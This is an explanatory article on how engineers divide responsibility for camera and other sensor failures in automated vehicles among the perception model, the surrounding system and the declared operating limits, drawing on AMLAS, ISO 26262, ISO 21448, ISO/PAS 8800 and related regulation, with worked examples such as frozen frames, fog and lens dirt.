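# Dividing responsibility for sensor failures between an AI model, the system around it and the limits of its declared use

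## How sensors fail, and the three places a failure can be handled

Driverless cars, delivery drones and farm robots use sensors to detect what is around them. Road vehicles mainly use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception software turns the sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a pedestrian twenty metres ahead and a kerb on the right. Much of that software is now a model, a mathematical function (usually a neural network) that developers fit to large sets of example data instead of writing its rules by hand.

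Sensors fail in many ways, and engineers have three options for each. They can require the model to keep working with bad data, build the rest of the system to detect or absorb the failure, or declare the condition outside the vehicle's permitted use. Their recorded decision is the allocation of that failure.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. It distinguishes between the model, the AI component and the system. The model is only the mathematical function. The AI component, which the guidance calls the "ML component", is the model together with the hardware and software that run it. The system is the whole product, including its sensors, other software and brakes.

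### From a fault to a hazard

ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety in road vehicles, divides a malfunction into stages. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard's definitions. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. An error is a gap between a measured or computed value and the correct one. A failure occurs when the part stops doing what its designers intended. A failure mode is a specific way a part can fail, such as a reading stuck at a single value.

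Computer scientists use a very similar chain. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, stresses that many errors never reach the outside of a system and so never cause it to fail. Engineers rely on this when they deal with sensor failures, because they cannot prevent every fault but can interrupt the chain later.

In a car, the chain might start with a fault in the camera's electronics that produces wrong pixel values. The model computes its output from those values and misses a pedestrian. The planning software has no pedestrian in its description of the scene, so it does not brake, and the car is now a hazard, meaning its state could lead to injury. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) makes the general point that faults early in a perception pipeline propagate through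 it.

How far a sensor failure propagates depends a good deal on how long it lasts. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case with a stopped car ahead. A tracker keeps a record of detected objects from one camera frame to the next, so it covers for the object detector's occasional misses. After nine consecutive misses, the tracker loses the stopped car. A calculation from the physics of the scene shows that five more, making fourteen in a row, lead to a crash. So one missed frame does no harm, and neither do many misses if good frames keep interrupting them. A mild condition that persists can therefore be worse than a severe but intermittent one.

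### Broken sensors and degraded input

A sensor can also deliver bad data while working properly. Low sun, fog and mud all spoil a camera's picture without breaking the camera, which is usually called degraded input. The standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic equipment, while ISO 21448, often called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers equipment that works as designed but is inadequate for the situation.

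The division between the two standards is not always clear. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults mainly under ISO 26262 and environmental ones under ISO 21448, but a failure caused by moisture entering through a cracked lens and condensing belongs under both. Sensor misalignment that develops with age may fall under either, depending on who does the analysis.

The distinction determines which of the company's safety analyses covers the problem, but it makes no difference to the model, which receives an array of pixel values and no information about their cause. A pale haze in the image may come from fog outside the car or from condensation on the lens. Possenti and colleagues call both kinds of problem "faults" because both corrupt the output of perception.

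Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, also put the two kinds in one list, with rain on the lens beside dead pixels and electrical overload. They examined how each part of a car's front camera could fail and recorded whether the camera then delivers an altered image or no image. This distinction is more useful for dividing responsibility, since a missing image is easy to notice while an altered one goes straight on to the model. Of their 26 failures, only two, a dead image processor and water inside the camera, lead only to a missing image. The other 24 can all produce an altered one.

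### One camera, four conditions

In this example, a car's forward camera sends pictures to a pedestrian detector, a neural network that draws a box around each person it finds. Four things can happen to those pictures.

**Image noise.** A camera's image signal processor, the chip that turns raw sensor values into a finished picture, also removes random speckle. Ceccarelli and Secci describe image noise as an error in that removal step, which leaves the picture grainy. The whole scene remains visible, but its edges are rougher and the speckle changes from frame to frame. The camera may not report a fault. Software can measure graininess in the picture, but a working camera produces similar grain at night.

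Possenti and colleagues have published a toolkit that deliberately damages recorded sensor data so that other researchers can test their systems on it. In its "silent failure" of a camera, the last healthy frame repeats. The picture is still sharp and well exposed, so no single frame shows that it is out of date. If the road was empty when the picture froze, the detector will keep finding an empty road.

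*Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025) shows that even a short delay matters. In a camera image only 0.2 seconds old, taken from a car moving at 30 miles per hour, two stationary vehicles no longer line up with the lidar measurements. The car travels about 2.7 metres in that time, and if the image stays frozen for two seconds, it travels about 27 metres. The data accompanying the image can reveal the delay, and Possenti and colleagues recommend checking timestamps and frame sequences. A timestamp check works only if the timestamp records when the camera took the picture, so it fails if software puts a new timestamp on an old frame.

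**Dirt on the lens.** Dirt hides or smears one part of the picture and stays there. A pedestrian behind the patch is missing from frame after frame, too long a gap for a tracker to fill. Ceccarelli and Secci note that anyone can wipe the outside of a lens, but dirt on the inside takes longer to remove and sometimes needs a specialist. An entirely black picture is easy to detect, but a small patch is harder because it can look like a dark object in the scene.

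**Heavy fog.** Fog scatters light on its way to the camera, so contrast drops across the whole picture and drops further with distance. Meteorologists express this with the Koschmieder relation, which Possenti and colleagues use to grade the simulated fog in their lidar data:

V = 3.912 / σ

Here σ is the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which the fog removes light, and V is the visibility, the distance at which a dark object keeps only 2% of its contrast. The constant follows from exponential decay, since e^(−σV) = 0.02 gives σV = 3.912. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a dark object at 50 metres keeps about 14% of its contrast. The camera will pass every self-test, because nothing in it is broken. Fog also shortens the range of lidar, though it affects radar much less.

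### Three destinations

It makes sense for the model to handle moderate noise. The developers add grainy pictures to the training data, specify how much grain the detector must tolerate, and test it up to that level. The specified tolerance is a robustness requirement. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as the ability to perform well on inputs that are similar but not identical to the training data, and they explicitly include variation from sensor failure.

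"Similar" is the most important word in that definition, because test results are weak evidence of how a model will handle an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. Nor can any amount of training enable the model to recover information that its input does not contain. For example, a detector that looks at one frame at a time cannot tell a frozen picture from a live one, so a requirement that it "cope" with frozen images would be meaningless.

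The system therefore has to handle the frozen image and many cases of dirt. For example, *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016) describes a camera for agricultural machines whose software checks the histogram of the raw image, which shows how many pixels fall at each brightness level. The check required no special ability from the model. When the experimenters covered a lens, the histogram left its expected range, and the software issued an error and did not analyse the images. On a field robot, the same error could stop the machine and call an operator.

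That check is a runtime monitor, a mechanism that tests during operation whether inputs, outputs or surroundings are still acceptable. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) divides the work into detecting that something has failed and identifying what it was. The system has several other means at its disposal:

- Filtering removes or replaces implausible values before anything uses them. The same idea works on the model's output, and Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who vanishes for a few frames behind an obstacle. People do not disappear, so the system can ignore the gap.
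- Redundancy supplies the same information from a second source. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that a driving system tolerated slight camera misalignment and gradual brightness changes because lidar made up for them, while a broken lens, blur or a blocked lens distorted the image significantly.
- A fallback is what the system does once it can no longer rely on an input. *REVIVE* (2026), a method for restoring pictures from a deliberately blocked or dirtied lens, leaves this step to the vehicle: if confidence in the restored picture is low, the car should turn to its other sensors, drive in a degraded mode or stop safely.

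All of these have drawbacks. Combining sensors works best when they fail independently, but Possenti and colleagues warn that frozen frames and calibration drift break that assumption, and that drift does so while each sensor still appears healthy. Fallbacks also create hazards. In a hazard analysis for an experimental vehicle, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) lists "no image from camera" as a cause of spurious safety stops, which are dangerous when they happen too often. Its remedies include a cross-check against lidar and diagnostics for the camera feed and picture quality. A monitor must catch real failures without triggering too often, and someone has to specify that balance numerically.

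Every automated vehicle has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. The makers can exclude conditions from the ODD, and the usual candidate is fog that reduces visibility below a certain level. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example for darkness. The developers assume that a pedestrian detector will work only in daylight, so the car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when the light falls below the stated limit.

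Excluding fog from the declared use removes the duty to detect pedestrians in it, but a car can still set off under a clear sky and meet a fog bank twenty minutes later. US regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in such poor visibility. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require developers to monitor their key assumptions throughout operation and to limit the risk when one no longer holds. In practice, an exclusion leaves the system with the smaller job of noticing when conditions are outside the declared use and getting the car to safety. If that job falls to a human driver, the engineers must also allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

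### Requirements, assumptions and failures without an owner

Engineers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It contains requirements and assumptions, which are easy to confuse because they can have the same wording. A requirement is something that somebody has to build and then demonstrate, whereas an assumption is something the engineers take as true in their argument.

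The team that trains a pedestrian detector might assume that the camera delivers a fresh frame every tenth of a second. This assumption offers no protection unless it is also a requirement on the team that writes the camera software, or a monitor checks it on the road. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to state hidden assumptions explicitly, either in the description of the operating environment or as additional requirements, and they give the reliability and availability of sensor outputs as an example.

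Their own template for a component's safety case also rests on the assumption that the system engineers correctly defined the safety requirements they allocated to the component. The evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the whole system. A component's safety case can therefore be sound even if the engineers have wrongly divided the work between the component and the rest of the system.

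If no team is responsible for a failure mode, the car can hit someone even when every team has met its requirements. For example, the detector team may assume that frames are fresh and the camera team may deliver well-formed frames, while nobody checks that the frames change. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure because, by their definition, a service can meet its specification and still fail if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

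## What standards and official guidance require

Most standards and official guidance require the company to decide for itself how to assign responsibility for each sensor failure, and to document that decision. The UN's rules for automated lane keeping come closest to a fixed answer, because they make the driving system as a whole responsible for detecting when its sensors' range has become too short.

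### Sensor failure in the AMLAS method

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, has six stages. Engineers first decide which of the system's safety requirements the AI component must meet. They then turn these into requirements on the model, prepare the data, train the model, test it and install it in the finished system.

Sensor failure comes up at several of these stages, and the owner is not always the same. If a car's camera might freeze, Hawkins and colleagues give the engineers at least five ways to deal with it:

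- While dividing up the safety requirements, they can count on a backup that does not use machine learning, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. The AI component's requirements may then be lighter. A person who supervises the system or takes over from it counts too.
- They can write a robustness requirement for the model, since the guidance's definition of robustness includes "system-level variability, e.g. sensor failure". One suggested starting point is a list of the ways in which the sensing technology is known to fail.
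- They can require a certain reliability from the camera, which makes the freeze a problem for the camera team.
- When they install the model, they can treat the frozen picture as an erroneous input, record it in a log, and build the rest of the system to detect it and respond safely.
- They can treat live pictures as a key assumption and monitor it on the road, in the same way that a car can monitor the light level.

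These options do not carry equal weight. In AMLAS, "shall" marks a requirement, while notes and examples only explain. The passages on redundancy, sensor failure as part of robustness, and sensor reliability are all notes. Engineers must consider erroneous inputs and monitor key assumptions, but they could meet every requirement in AMLAS without requiring the model to cope with a sensor failure. The guidance's sample robustness requirements for a pedestrian detector cover only lighting and the pedestrian's pose.

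The engineers record the requirements they have allocated to the AI component in a document that every later stage depends on. AMLAS lists what to consider when writing it, including the system's architecture, its surroundings and the people involved, but gives no rule for choosing between, say, a robustness requirement and a monitor. If the team cannot fully express an allocated requirement in terms of the model, it goes back to the system's safety engineers. The guidance's example is a real-time deadline, which depends on the hardware as well as the model.

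Near the end, the engineers must justify their belief that they have identified enough of the possible erroneous inputs and outputs. This is the main safeguard against overlooking a type of failure, but it helps with frozen frames only if somebody has thought of them by then.

### The 2025 version of the method

The York team later published AMLAS as a journal article, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which kept the six stages but reworked the last one. Engineers now keep a log of deployment assumptions instead of the 2021 version's log of predicted erroneous behaviour. These assumptions cover the computing hardware, the type of sensors, the software libraries and the inputs that the model is likely to receive. The new safety argument also replaces the specific claim that the system would tolerate erroneous inputs with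 the broader claim that a process running throughout the product's life will deal acceptably with any assumption that fails to hold.

The new version is clearer that the wider system must have a way to recover if the component stops meeting its safety requirements during use, such as switching to another component or mode of operation. Paterson and colleagues treat redundancy and recovery as ordinary system engineering, not as specific to machine learning.

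The article is less clear about what the model must tolerate. Its passage on robustness mentions sensor noise, whereas the 2021 note mentioned sensor failure. Tolerating only noise would be a much smaller duty, because noise is only one kind of sensor problem. However, the article does not present this as a deliberate change, and it may just be a difference in wording.

Its worked example is a stop-sign detector. The engineers require the detector to find a sign in 95% of frames once the car is within 80 metres, to report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. For the model, they translate these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This single score reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many it reports falsely and how closely its boxes fit the signs.

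The model has to reach that score across a table of conditions that includes rain and fog from "none" to "high", several angles of glare, dark and bright surroundings, and obscuration of up to 50%. The model must therefore handle fog, which other developers might exclude from the permitted use. The table has no row for a frozen, dead or misaligned camera.

If the camera froze on an empty road, the detector would miss the next stop sign in every frame and would still fail the 95% requirement. The requirement applies to the detector, but only the camera software or a monitor could prevent the miss.

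Paterson and colleagues also describe how to find the limit of what the model can handle. Testers add increasingly thick artificial fog to the pictures. In an illustrative plot, the model's score falls below 0.90 once the fog setting exceeds 0.5. If fog never gets that thick in normal operation, the engineers can argue that the model is robust enough.

In effect, the 0.5 limit makes the model responsible for thinner fog and someone else responsible for thicker fog. That other party needs a way to tell on the road when the fog has passed the limit, which is not trivial because 0.5 is a setting in a fog simulation, not a visibility in metres. The article calls for monitors that detect when a component is operating outside its safe scope, but its worked example does not include one for fog. The example's deployment stage deals with a change of software library.

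### The automotive standards

Carmakers work with three ISO documents. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Its hazard analysis rates each dangerous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the event matters, and how easily people could control it. These ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Events below A are rated "QM", for quality management, and the standard requires no special safety measures for them.

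In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and two colleagues, all at the chipmaker Qualcomm, give failures of front and rear-view cameras as an example of level B.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. The full text is available only for purchase, but the free preview gives typical causes of these hazards. One is that the function cannot perceive its surroundings correctly. Another is that an algorithm lacks robustness to variations in sensor input, which the introduction links in particular to machine learning.

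*STEAM & MoSAFE*, a 2023 paper on AI in automated driving, describes how such hazards arise. A component has a functional insufficiency, such as a detector's weakness in poor contrast. This has no effect until a triggering condition, a particular combination of circumstances, activates it. For a missed pedestrian, the triggering condition would be the pedestrian together with whatever made them hard to see, such as bad weather or unusual clothing. The detector's wrong output then contributes to dangerous behaviour by the vehicle.

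ISO 21448 does not apply to faults that ISO 26262 covers, so someone has to sort the possible causes of an accident between the two. This is easy when electronics break. In a German case study, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), only 55 of the initial 103 scenarios that could lead to a hazard had a cause that could fall under ISO 21448. The causes that the analysts removed were mainly faults in control units and communication networks, which they considered obvious cases for ISO 26262.

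The preview of ISO 21448 also lists the types of measure a company can take against an insufficiency: modifying the system, restricting the function, handing authority over to someone else, and addressing foreseeable misuse. Restricting the function is close to an exclusion, and handing over authority is a fallback. Modifying the system could mean using a better model, a second sensor or a monitor, so this measure doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the model and the rest of the system.

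ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies, according to its free preview. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish before there is agreement on a full standard. It covers both AI that performs a driving function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, such as a neural network that checks whether a lens is blocked.

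The specification does not cover hazard analysis, which stays with the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Its guidance is relevant where safety requirements can foreseeably be allocated to the AI. So, like AMLAS, it is not much use until those requirements have been allocated from outside. According to its introduction, the range of applications is too wide, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on products or processes.

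Two of the three documents are due to change. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, but ISO moved a revision to the working-draft stage on July 3, 2026. As of June 2026, ISO listed ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

### A dirty lens

The boundary between these documents can be hard to draw, as with mud on a camera lens. The mud is environmental interference, so it falls under ISO 21448, where Possenti and colleagues class it as a performance limitation and triggering condition. The triggering condition would be the patch of mud with a pedestrian behind it, and the performance limitation would be the system's inability to detect either the pedestrian or the mud.

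Now suppose that the car also has a lens washer and software that looks for blocked pictures. The same patch of mud can then cause a crash for several different reasons. The scopes of the three documents would sort them roughly as follows:

| Why the mud caused harm | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Nobody specified a check for blocked pictures | ISO 21448, as an insufficient specification |
| The check worked as designed but mistook a thin film of mud for haze | ISO 21448, as a performance insufficiency |
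| The check was a neural network with the same weakness | ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 21448 to AI |
| The processor running the check failed | ISO 26262 |
| The washer's control electronics failed | ISO 26262 |

The cause of a sensor failure determines which team analyses it, how that team rates the risk and what evidence it needs. Two teams can therefore both overlook mud on a camera lens while each stays within the scope of its own standard. The engineers who work on malfunctions under ISO 26262 may leave the mud out because nothing has broken, while those who work on ISO 21448 may assume that the camera's diagnostics, which ISO 26262 covers, will report a blocked lens. The ISO committee evidently expected the boundary to need explaining, because its 2021 draft of ISO 21448 set aside about ten pages of an annex for the interaction with ISO 26262.

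As with fog, the car would still need to notice and respond to a dirty lens even if the company tried to avoid the analysis by making a clean lens a condition of use. A passing lorry can cover the lens in mud in a moment while the car is driving at speed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a vehicle should have an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces it out of its ODD.

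### A worked division under ISO/PAS 8800

Abbaspour and colleagues apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception module uses GPS, cameras and radar to determine whether the car is on a permitted road. If the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, the module may wrongly classify that road as permitted and offer the feature where it is unsafe.

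They first apply the ISO 26262 hazard analysis and reach a rating of QM, because the possible injuries are severe but the situation is uncommon and a driver could normally control it. In their table, they justify this on the grounds that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is allowed. They then assess the same problem under ISO 21448 and find the same severity and controllability. Under that standard, however, the risk must be assessed further whenever both ratings are above zero.

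The two analyses divide responsibility differently. The ISO 26262 analysis relies on the driver to handle the mistake and gives the module no safety requirement, whereas the module may need one under the ISO 21448 analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that a QM rating does not justify leaving an AI component out of the safety analysis, especially as drivers may not know exactly where they are allowed to use the feature.

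They go on to derive a set of requirements, which together form a fairly complete allocation:

- The model must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when GPS is off by up to 5 metres, when camera frames are blurred or noisy, or in light to moderate rain or fog.
- Every ten minutes, the module must check its sensors. If GPS has drifted by more than 10 metres, or the camera's calibration is off by more than 2 pixels, it must recalibrate or switch to other sensors.
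- If the estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres within 30 seconds, the module must alert the driver and slow the car to 10 km/h or less.
- If a sensor provides no valid data for more than 200 milliseconds, the module must change how much weight it gives to each sensor. If its overall confidence then stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds, the car must reduce its maximum speed and ask the driver to take over.

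The numbers make this far easier to check than a general instruction to "handle sensor failures", but they leave a gap. A GPS drift of 7 metres over ten minutes would be more than the model has to tolerate, less than the self-check looks for, and too slow for the 30-second limit. The only protection left would be the module's confidence score, which has to fall below 0.80 before the car requests a safe state. That score could stay above 0.80 even when the module is wrong about its position.

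A frozen camera raises a similar problem. The 200-millisecond rule depends on whether data is "valid", which the requirements do not define. An old frame with a new timestamp may well pass as valid. Abbaspour and colleagues offer their list only as a proof of concept, and a real project would need to add to it. But the example shows that a team can assign responsibility for every failure it has thought of and still leave part of one unassigned because of a gap between two thresholds.

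### The EU AI Act, aviation and space

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The duty applies to the AI system as a whole, so a company could meet it with a more robust model, a second sensor or a safe stop. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

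The Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to existing vehicle and aviation law. Article 15 does not apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under those laws.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in the second issue of a concept paper in 2024. The paper separates two sets of operating conditions that car engineers often combine. One set applies to the whole AI-based system and the other to the part that contains the model. This makes it possible to specify conditions in which an aircraft may fly but its model may not be used, and to state that something else must then perform the model's function.

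EASA also wants the system to monitor its inputs and tell users when those inputs fall outside the range or distribution for which the developers can guarantee performance. This clearly makes the system responsible for flagging inputs that look unusual, such as a heavily smeared picture. However, a check on range and distribution alone would miss a frozen picture of an ordinary runway.

The matching industry standard, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, comes from a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE. European space projects have a handbook on machine learning, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A. Handbooks in that series offer only non-binding guidance, so each project still has to decide who handles a failed sensor.

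### The UN rules on automated lane keeping

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without constant supervision by the driver. Manufacturers must meet it to get such a system approved in countries that apply it, so it has more force than the guidance from York or EASA.

The regulation requires the system to check itself for failures and to confirm its performance at all times. It can confirm its performance, for example, by verifying that the sensors have detected at least one object as far away as the manufacturer's declared detection range since the car started. The system must also have strategies for conditions that shorten that range, such as slowing down, returning control to the driver or preventing activation. The manufacturer must show that wear and ageing will not bring the sensors below the required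 minimum during the vehicle's life.

These duties largely avoid the need to sort causes. If mud, fog or a failing sensor shortens the detection range, the system has to respond, whether or not anything has malfunctioned. The regulation makes the system responsible for responding but does not specify which part should detect the shorter range, so the manufacturer still has to divide that work between the model, the camera software and any separate monitor.

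Detection range is also an incomplete measure of what a camera can see. A small patch of mud at the edge of the lens could hide a pedestrian while the camera still detects distant cars straight ahead. A self-check based only on range would miss the mud, so the manufacturer would need another check for the edge of the picture.

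## How the division is worked out and written down

The standards leave the division to the company. Its engineers list what can go wrong with the sensor data, trace each problem to the harm it could cause, and assign it to the model, the surrounding system or the limits of declared use. They record these choices in a table with one entry per failure mode, which other people can check for gaps.

### Listing what can go wrong

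Engineers can build the list of failures from the parts of the sensor or from the data it delivers. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. Engineers divide the sensor into components, write down how each one can fail, and work out what each failure does to the output. Ceccarelli and Secci found their 26 camera failures this way.

Possenti and colleagues record each fault's root cause, mechanism, visible symptom, sensor type and affected subsystem. One physical cause can need two entries because it can produce faults that call for different checks. Heat, for example, can deform part of a sensor, which is a hardware fault, or slowly shift its calibration.

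Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) starts from what is supposed to flow through the system. Chemical engineers developed it in the 1970s for pipework. A team of specialists combines an item, one of its properties and a guide word to suggest a deviation. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, a 2018 paper, gives the example of a valve, its flow and the words "too much". For software, the team analyses the flow of data instead of liquid.

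The 2018 paper also points out that the standard guide words don't cover the tasks of an automated vehicle, so engineers have to adapt them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) did this for a medical robot. It expanded the guide word "value", which originally meant that the data was wrong, to also cover misinterpreted sensor data, incorrect movements and excessive force. The broader definition is useful for finding hazards but less useful for assigning them, because it groups wrong data, which is a problem with the sensor, with misinterpreted data, which may be a problem with the model.

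For the pedestrian detector, the flow to examine is the delivery of a new camera frame every tenth of a second. A team might apply the guide words like this:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | No frame arrives | Dead image processor |
| Late | The frame shows the road as it was some time ago | Overloaded computer |
| Frozen | Frames arrive on time but repeat an old picture | Software that resends the last healthy frame |
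| Wrong value | The pixel values misrepresent the scene | Noise, fog |
| Part of | A piece of the picture is missing | Dirt on the lens |

"Frozen" is worth adding as a separate guide word, because a team that used only "no" might specify only a check for missing frames.

Each method partly makes up for the other's gaps. An FMEA can easily miss fog, since no part of the camera fails, whereas HAZOP includes it under "wrong value". But "wrong value" also covers dozens of different faults, and an engineer designing a monitor needs the detail that an FMEA provides.

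Neither method guarantees a complete list. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that HAZOP depends heavily on the analysts, and that its results become questionable if the study's boundary is vague or if there are too many or too few guide words. The number of cases also grows quickly once faults can occur together. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit contains 94 ways to damage camera, lidar and radar data, which makes 4,371 possible pairs. No team will analyse all of them by hand, so it makes sense to start with pairs that share a cause, such as fog and lens condensation on a cold, damp morning.

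### Tracing each problem to a hazard

An item on the list matters for safety only if it can lead to harm. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, trace perception failures through the "world model", the vehicle's description of its surroundings. The decision-making software has to treat this description as true because it has nothing to check it against. If the description is wrong, the software can drive the car into a pedestrian even when it is working correctly.

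A "hazardous internal system state" is a significant difference between the world model and reality. The word "significant" is needed because every world model is slightly out of date and imprecise. Engineers therefore have to decide how large an error must be before it becomes dangerous.

Molloy and McDermid start analysing the whole vehicle with three prompts: the vehicle fails to do something it should, does something it should not, or does the right thing incorrectly. A frozen image can lead to more than one of these. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake for a car that has since driven away and be hit from behind. Braking hard would prevent the first accident but cause the second, so the engineers have to trace both before they choose a response.

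The next step is to rate the hazard. *SaSeVAL* (2021) gives a short example for a function that warns an automated car about roadworks. Under the guide word "no", the car receives no warning, keeps control and crashes into the roadworks. The analysts rate severity, exposure and controllability 3 each. They give controllability this rating because nobody expects the driver to watch the road in automated mode. The ratings result in integrity level C and a safety goal that the car must not miss the warning without returning control to a human.

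The hazard a sensor failure causes can depend on how long the failure lasts. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, studied an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. If the camera briefly delivers no data, the robot may drift off course in the current. Their remedies are an acoustic guidance system, a route planned in advance, and keeping a maximum safe distance when the robot is uncertain. If the data stops permanently, they list running out of power as the hazard and a monitor that checks for blank images as the remedy.

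Engineers also need to look at what happens to the model's output later in the system. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) recommends tracing every failure back to its causes and forward to its effects, because later parts of a system can dampen or amplify an error. For example, an output that flickers between two values does little harm if the next component ignores small fluctuations, but the error may grow if that component is just as unstable.

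The engineers can draw all of this as a fault tree, with the accident at the top and its causes below. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that logic gates connect the causes. An AND gate means that several events must happen together, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. A frozen camera causes a collision only if the picture freezes, the monitor misses it and the model's error is dangerous, so these three events go under an AND gate. Noise, dirt and fog have similar branches, and an OR gate joins them all at the top.

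### Choosing the owner

Developers can start by asking whether the damaged data still contains the information the model needs. They can make the model responsible for a moderately grainy picture, which still contains that information. If the picture freezes, the information is missing, so something else has to detect the freeze in time and step in.

The time available depends on the car's speed, its braking and its distance from the hazard. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, and a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead just after the picture freezes. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.4² / (2 × 5) ≈ 18 metres to stop. That leaves 22 metres, which it covers in about 1.6 seconds. In that time, the system has to detect the freeze, choose a response and apply the brakes. ISO 26262 uses the term "fault-tolerant time interval"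 for the time between a fault and the hazardous event it could cause.

If no monitor can meet the deadline, the engineers can add a second sensor that keeps working during the freeze, or they can lower the car's maximum speed. They can also consider excluding a condition such as fog from the declared use, although the car still has to recognise that condition. Exclusions that don't depend on recognition are safer, such as limiting a robot to a warehouse, where it won't encounter fog.

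The people who assign responsibility for the whole vehicle usually don't know how each component works inside, so they assign it in layers. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), the University of York's companion to AMLAS for whole systems, describes the process. Engineers write safety requirements for the vehicle, divide the design into subsystems, allocate requirements to each, and repeat this at every level. Lower-level requirements must preserve the intent of those above.

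That intent is easily lost. A vehicle-level requirement to "detect loss of camera data" could become a camera-level requirement to "report missing frames", which would leave out frozen ones. A document linking the two requirements would still look complete. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components*, therefore argue that engineers must also explain why the lower-level requirements are sufficient. They found that neither SACE nor AMLAS gives detailed guidance on writing clear safety requirements for a learned component or judging whether those requirements are good enough. Choosing the owner still takes a lot of engineering judgement.

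### What an entry contains

Qi and colleagues' tables have columns for the deviation, the hazard, the cause and the mitigation. This is most of what a team needs to find problems, but the tables have no column for who provides the mitigation or how quickly it must work. For the robot's corrupted camera data, for example, the mitigation is simply a reliable camera. An entry that divides responsibility needs the following:

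- The failure mode, described by what happens to the data. "Camera fault" is too vague, because a dead camera and a frozen one need different checks.
- Its size and duration. A patch of dirt that covers 2% of the picture may be the model's job, while one that covers 20% is the system's. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit has four levels of severity for this kind of grading, and it can inject a fault for a limited run of frames or continuously.
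- How the system detects it, including which signal the monitor uses. If nothing detects it, the entry should state that openly.
- The owner. This should be a named team, even if the allocation is to "the system" or to an exclusion.
- The response and the time allowed for it.
- The evidence that the owner can do the job.
- The remaining risk once the owner has done it.

Here is how two entries might look for the car with the forward camera. The values are invented.

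| | Frozen image | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Frames arrive on time but repeat an old picture | Fog lowers contrast across the picture |
| Size and duration | Whole picture, for 0.3 seconds or more | Visibility below 100 metres, for any duration |
| Detection | Camera software compares frame counters and pixel values | A monitor estimates visibility from image contrast and lidar range |
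| Owner | Camera software team | Excluded from the ODD; the vehicle safety team owns the monitor |
| Response and time allowed | Begin braking within 1.6 seconds of the freeze, guided by lidar and radar | Slow down within 2 seconds, then hand over or stop safely |
| Evidence | 1,000 deliberately frozen recordings | Drives in natural fog and on a test track |
| Remaining risk | 0.0000005 dangerous errors per hour | 0.00004 dangerous errors per hour |

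The fog column has an owner even though fog is excluded. Without one, the exclusion would only be a sentence in the car's documentation.

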